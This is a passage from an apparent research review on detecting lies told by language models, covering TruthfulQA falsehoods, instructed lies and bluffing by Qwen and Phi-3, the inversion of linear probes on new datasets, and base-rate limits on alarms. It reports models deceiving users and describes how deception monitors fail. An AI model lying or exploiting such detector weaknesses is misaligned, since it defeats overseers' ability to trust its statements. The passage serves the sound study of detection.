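A reversal also occurs when a model answers honestly but first favours a tempting wrong answer. Hu and colleagues found this with capital cities, and Deng found it with negated sentences. The final answer is usually right in those cases, whereas in a lie the earlier answer is usually the right one. A detector without access to the correct answer can register only that one answer replaced another.

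Models can move from the truth to a falsehood even when nobody has asked them to lie. *TRACE* (2026) gives an example from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions. The truthful option rejected the question's premise, and the other six repeated stereotypes about astrology. In all 15 models tested, the truthful option gained support at an intermediate layer, but the final answer was false. One could call this a lie, or say that the models ended up repeating what people commonly write. In two of the models, support for the truth peaked as early as layer 3, which seems too soon for a considered judgment about astrology. This evidence also comes from a single question.

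Another problem is that most experiments on lying use a prompt that tells the model to lie. The verdict's path may then reflect the processing needed to follow an unusual instruction. Spontaneous lies are harder to collect. When Nyoma used only social pressure, Qwen gave in on one of 27 facts that it knew. In a bluffing game, the model had to make the user believe something false but could choose the falsehood. Qwen2.5-7B lied about 24 of 35 facts and Phi-3-mini about 11 of 35. Each lie had a higher residual rank than a truthful answer about the same fact. But the models were still following an instruction to deceive, so the result does not show how a model would lie in pursuit of its own goal.

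Some falsehoods that a model is instructed to tell are hardly lies. EleutherAI, a research group that studies open language models, gives the example of a reply that places Ankara in Turkey, announces a deceptive answer, and then places the city in Luxembourg. The model states something it represents as false, but a reader of the whole reply would not be deceived. And *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (Haralambiev, 2026) argues that a model that sincerely holds a false view has no internal conflict to detect.

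### Probes that point the wrong way

EleutherAI took part in Aletheia's Quest, a lie-detection contest that Cadenza Labs and the National Deep Inference Fabric ran in July 2026. Nineteen teams tried to detect lies told by models with 27 to 120 billion parameters. In one track, detectors could read and question the suspect model and use a smaller model as a judge. In the other, they could also read that model's activations.

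After the contest, EleutherAI tested five linear probes on a wide range of datasets, including factual lies, denials of knowledge and concealment by AI agents. Every probe worked very well on some datasets, but each also showed a statistically significant inversion on at least one new dataset, giving honest replies higher lie scores than lies. EleutherAI suggests that the probes detect real signals, but that how those signals relate to lying changes with the context. For example, a probe trained on confident truths and hesitant lies might learn to treat hesitation as a sign of lying. It would then give honest doubts higher lie scores than rehearsed lies.

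We can't tell from the contest's results how classifiers trained on whole paths would do. These classifiers could invert for the same reason, since they learn from the same kinds of examples. The path may also depend on the kind of lie. EleutherAI noticed, though only anecdotally, that models often deny a true claim immediately but hedge before they assert a false one. A detector trained only on false denials might therefore miss false assertions.

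Access to activations gave EleutherAI little advantage. On the contest's validation data, its best methods had a mean AUROC of 0.926 without activations and 0.945 with them. Both relied mainly on a judge model that checked the facts in a reply. The method with activations added the suspect model's own assessment of the conversation, and used a linear probe only when the transcript involved software tools and contained no claims to check. Another team, SAIN Groningen, finished ahead with about 0.95 and 0.97.

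A judge model can sometimes detect a lie even when the reply contains no useful information. EleutherAI collected 60 trivia questions that Gemma 3 27B always answered correctly and 60 that it always got wrong, and paired each with the same reply, which denied knowing the answer. The reply was therefore a lie for the first 60 questions and honest for the rest. Three judge models separated the lies from the honest replies with AUROCs between 0.66 and 0.76. Whether one judge could answer the question was a better predictor, with an AUROC of about 0.82. Language models learn from similar texts, so the questions one model can answer are a good guide to those another can answer. A lie detector that reads a model's layers should also have to outperform this simple baseline.

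### How many alarms would be right

Even an accurate detector raises mostly false alarms if lies are rare. Suppose it catches 90% of lies and wrongly flags 5% of honest statements, and 1% of all statements are lies. Among 10,000 statements, 100 are lies, and the detector catches 90 of them. It also flags 495 of the 9,900 honest statements. Only 90 of the 585 alarms are correct, or about 15%. In general, if π is the share of lies, H the share of lies caught and F the share of honest statements flagged, then

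share of alarms that are correct = πH / [πH + (1 − π)F]

This detector would look excellent in a typical experiment. If half of the test statements were lies, 95% of its alarms would be correct. If the scores for lies and honest statements were normally distributed with equal spread, its AUROC would be 0.98, slightly above the best result in the contest.

If 1% of statements are lies and a detector catches 90% of them, it must flag no more than 0.9% of honest statements for at least half of its alarms to be correct. A detector can be good at ranking lies above honest statements and still fail to meet this requirement, as one of Al Zami and colleagues' probes did.

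A second detector could check the statements the first one flags. If it had the same error rates and made its errors independently, it would confirm 81 of the 90 lies and about 25 of the 495 false alarms, so 77% of the remaining alarms would be correct. Two readouts of the same model are unlikely to err independently, though, because a difficult question can produce an unsettled path in both.
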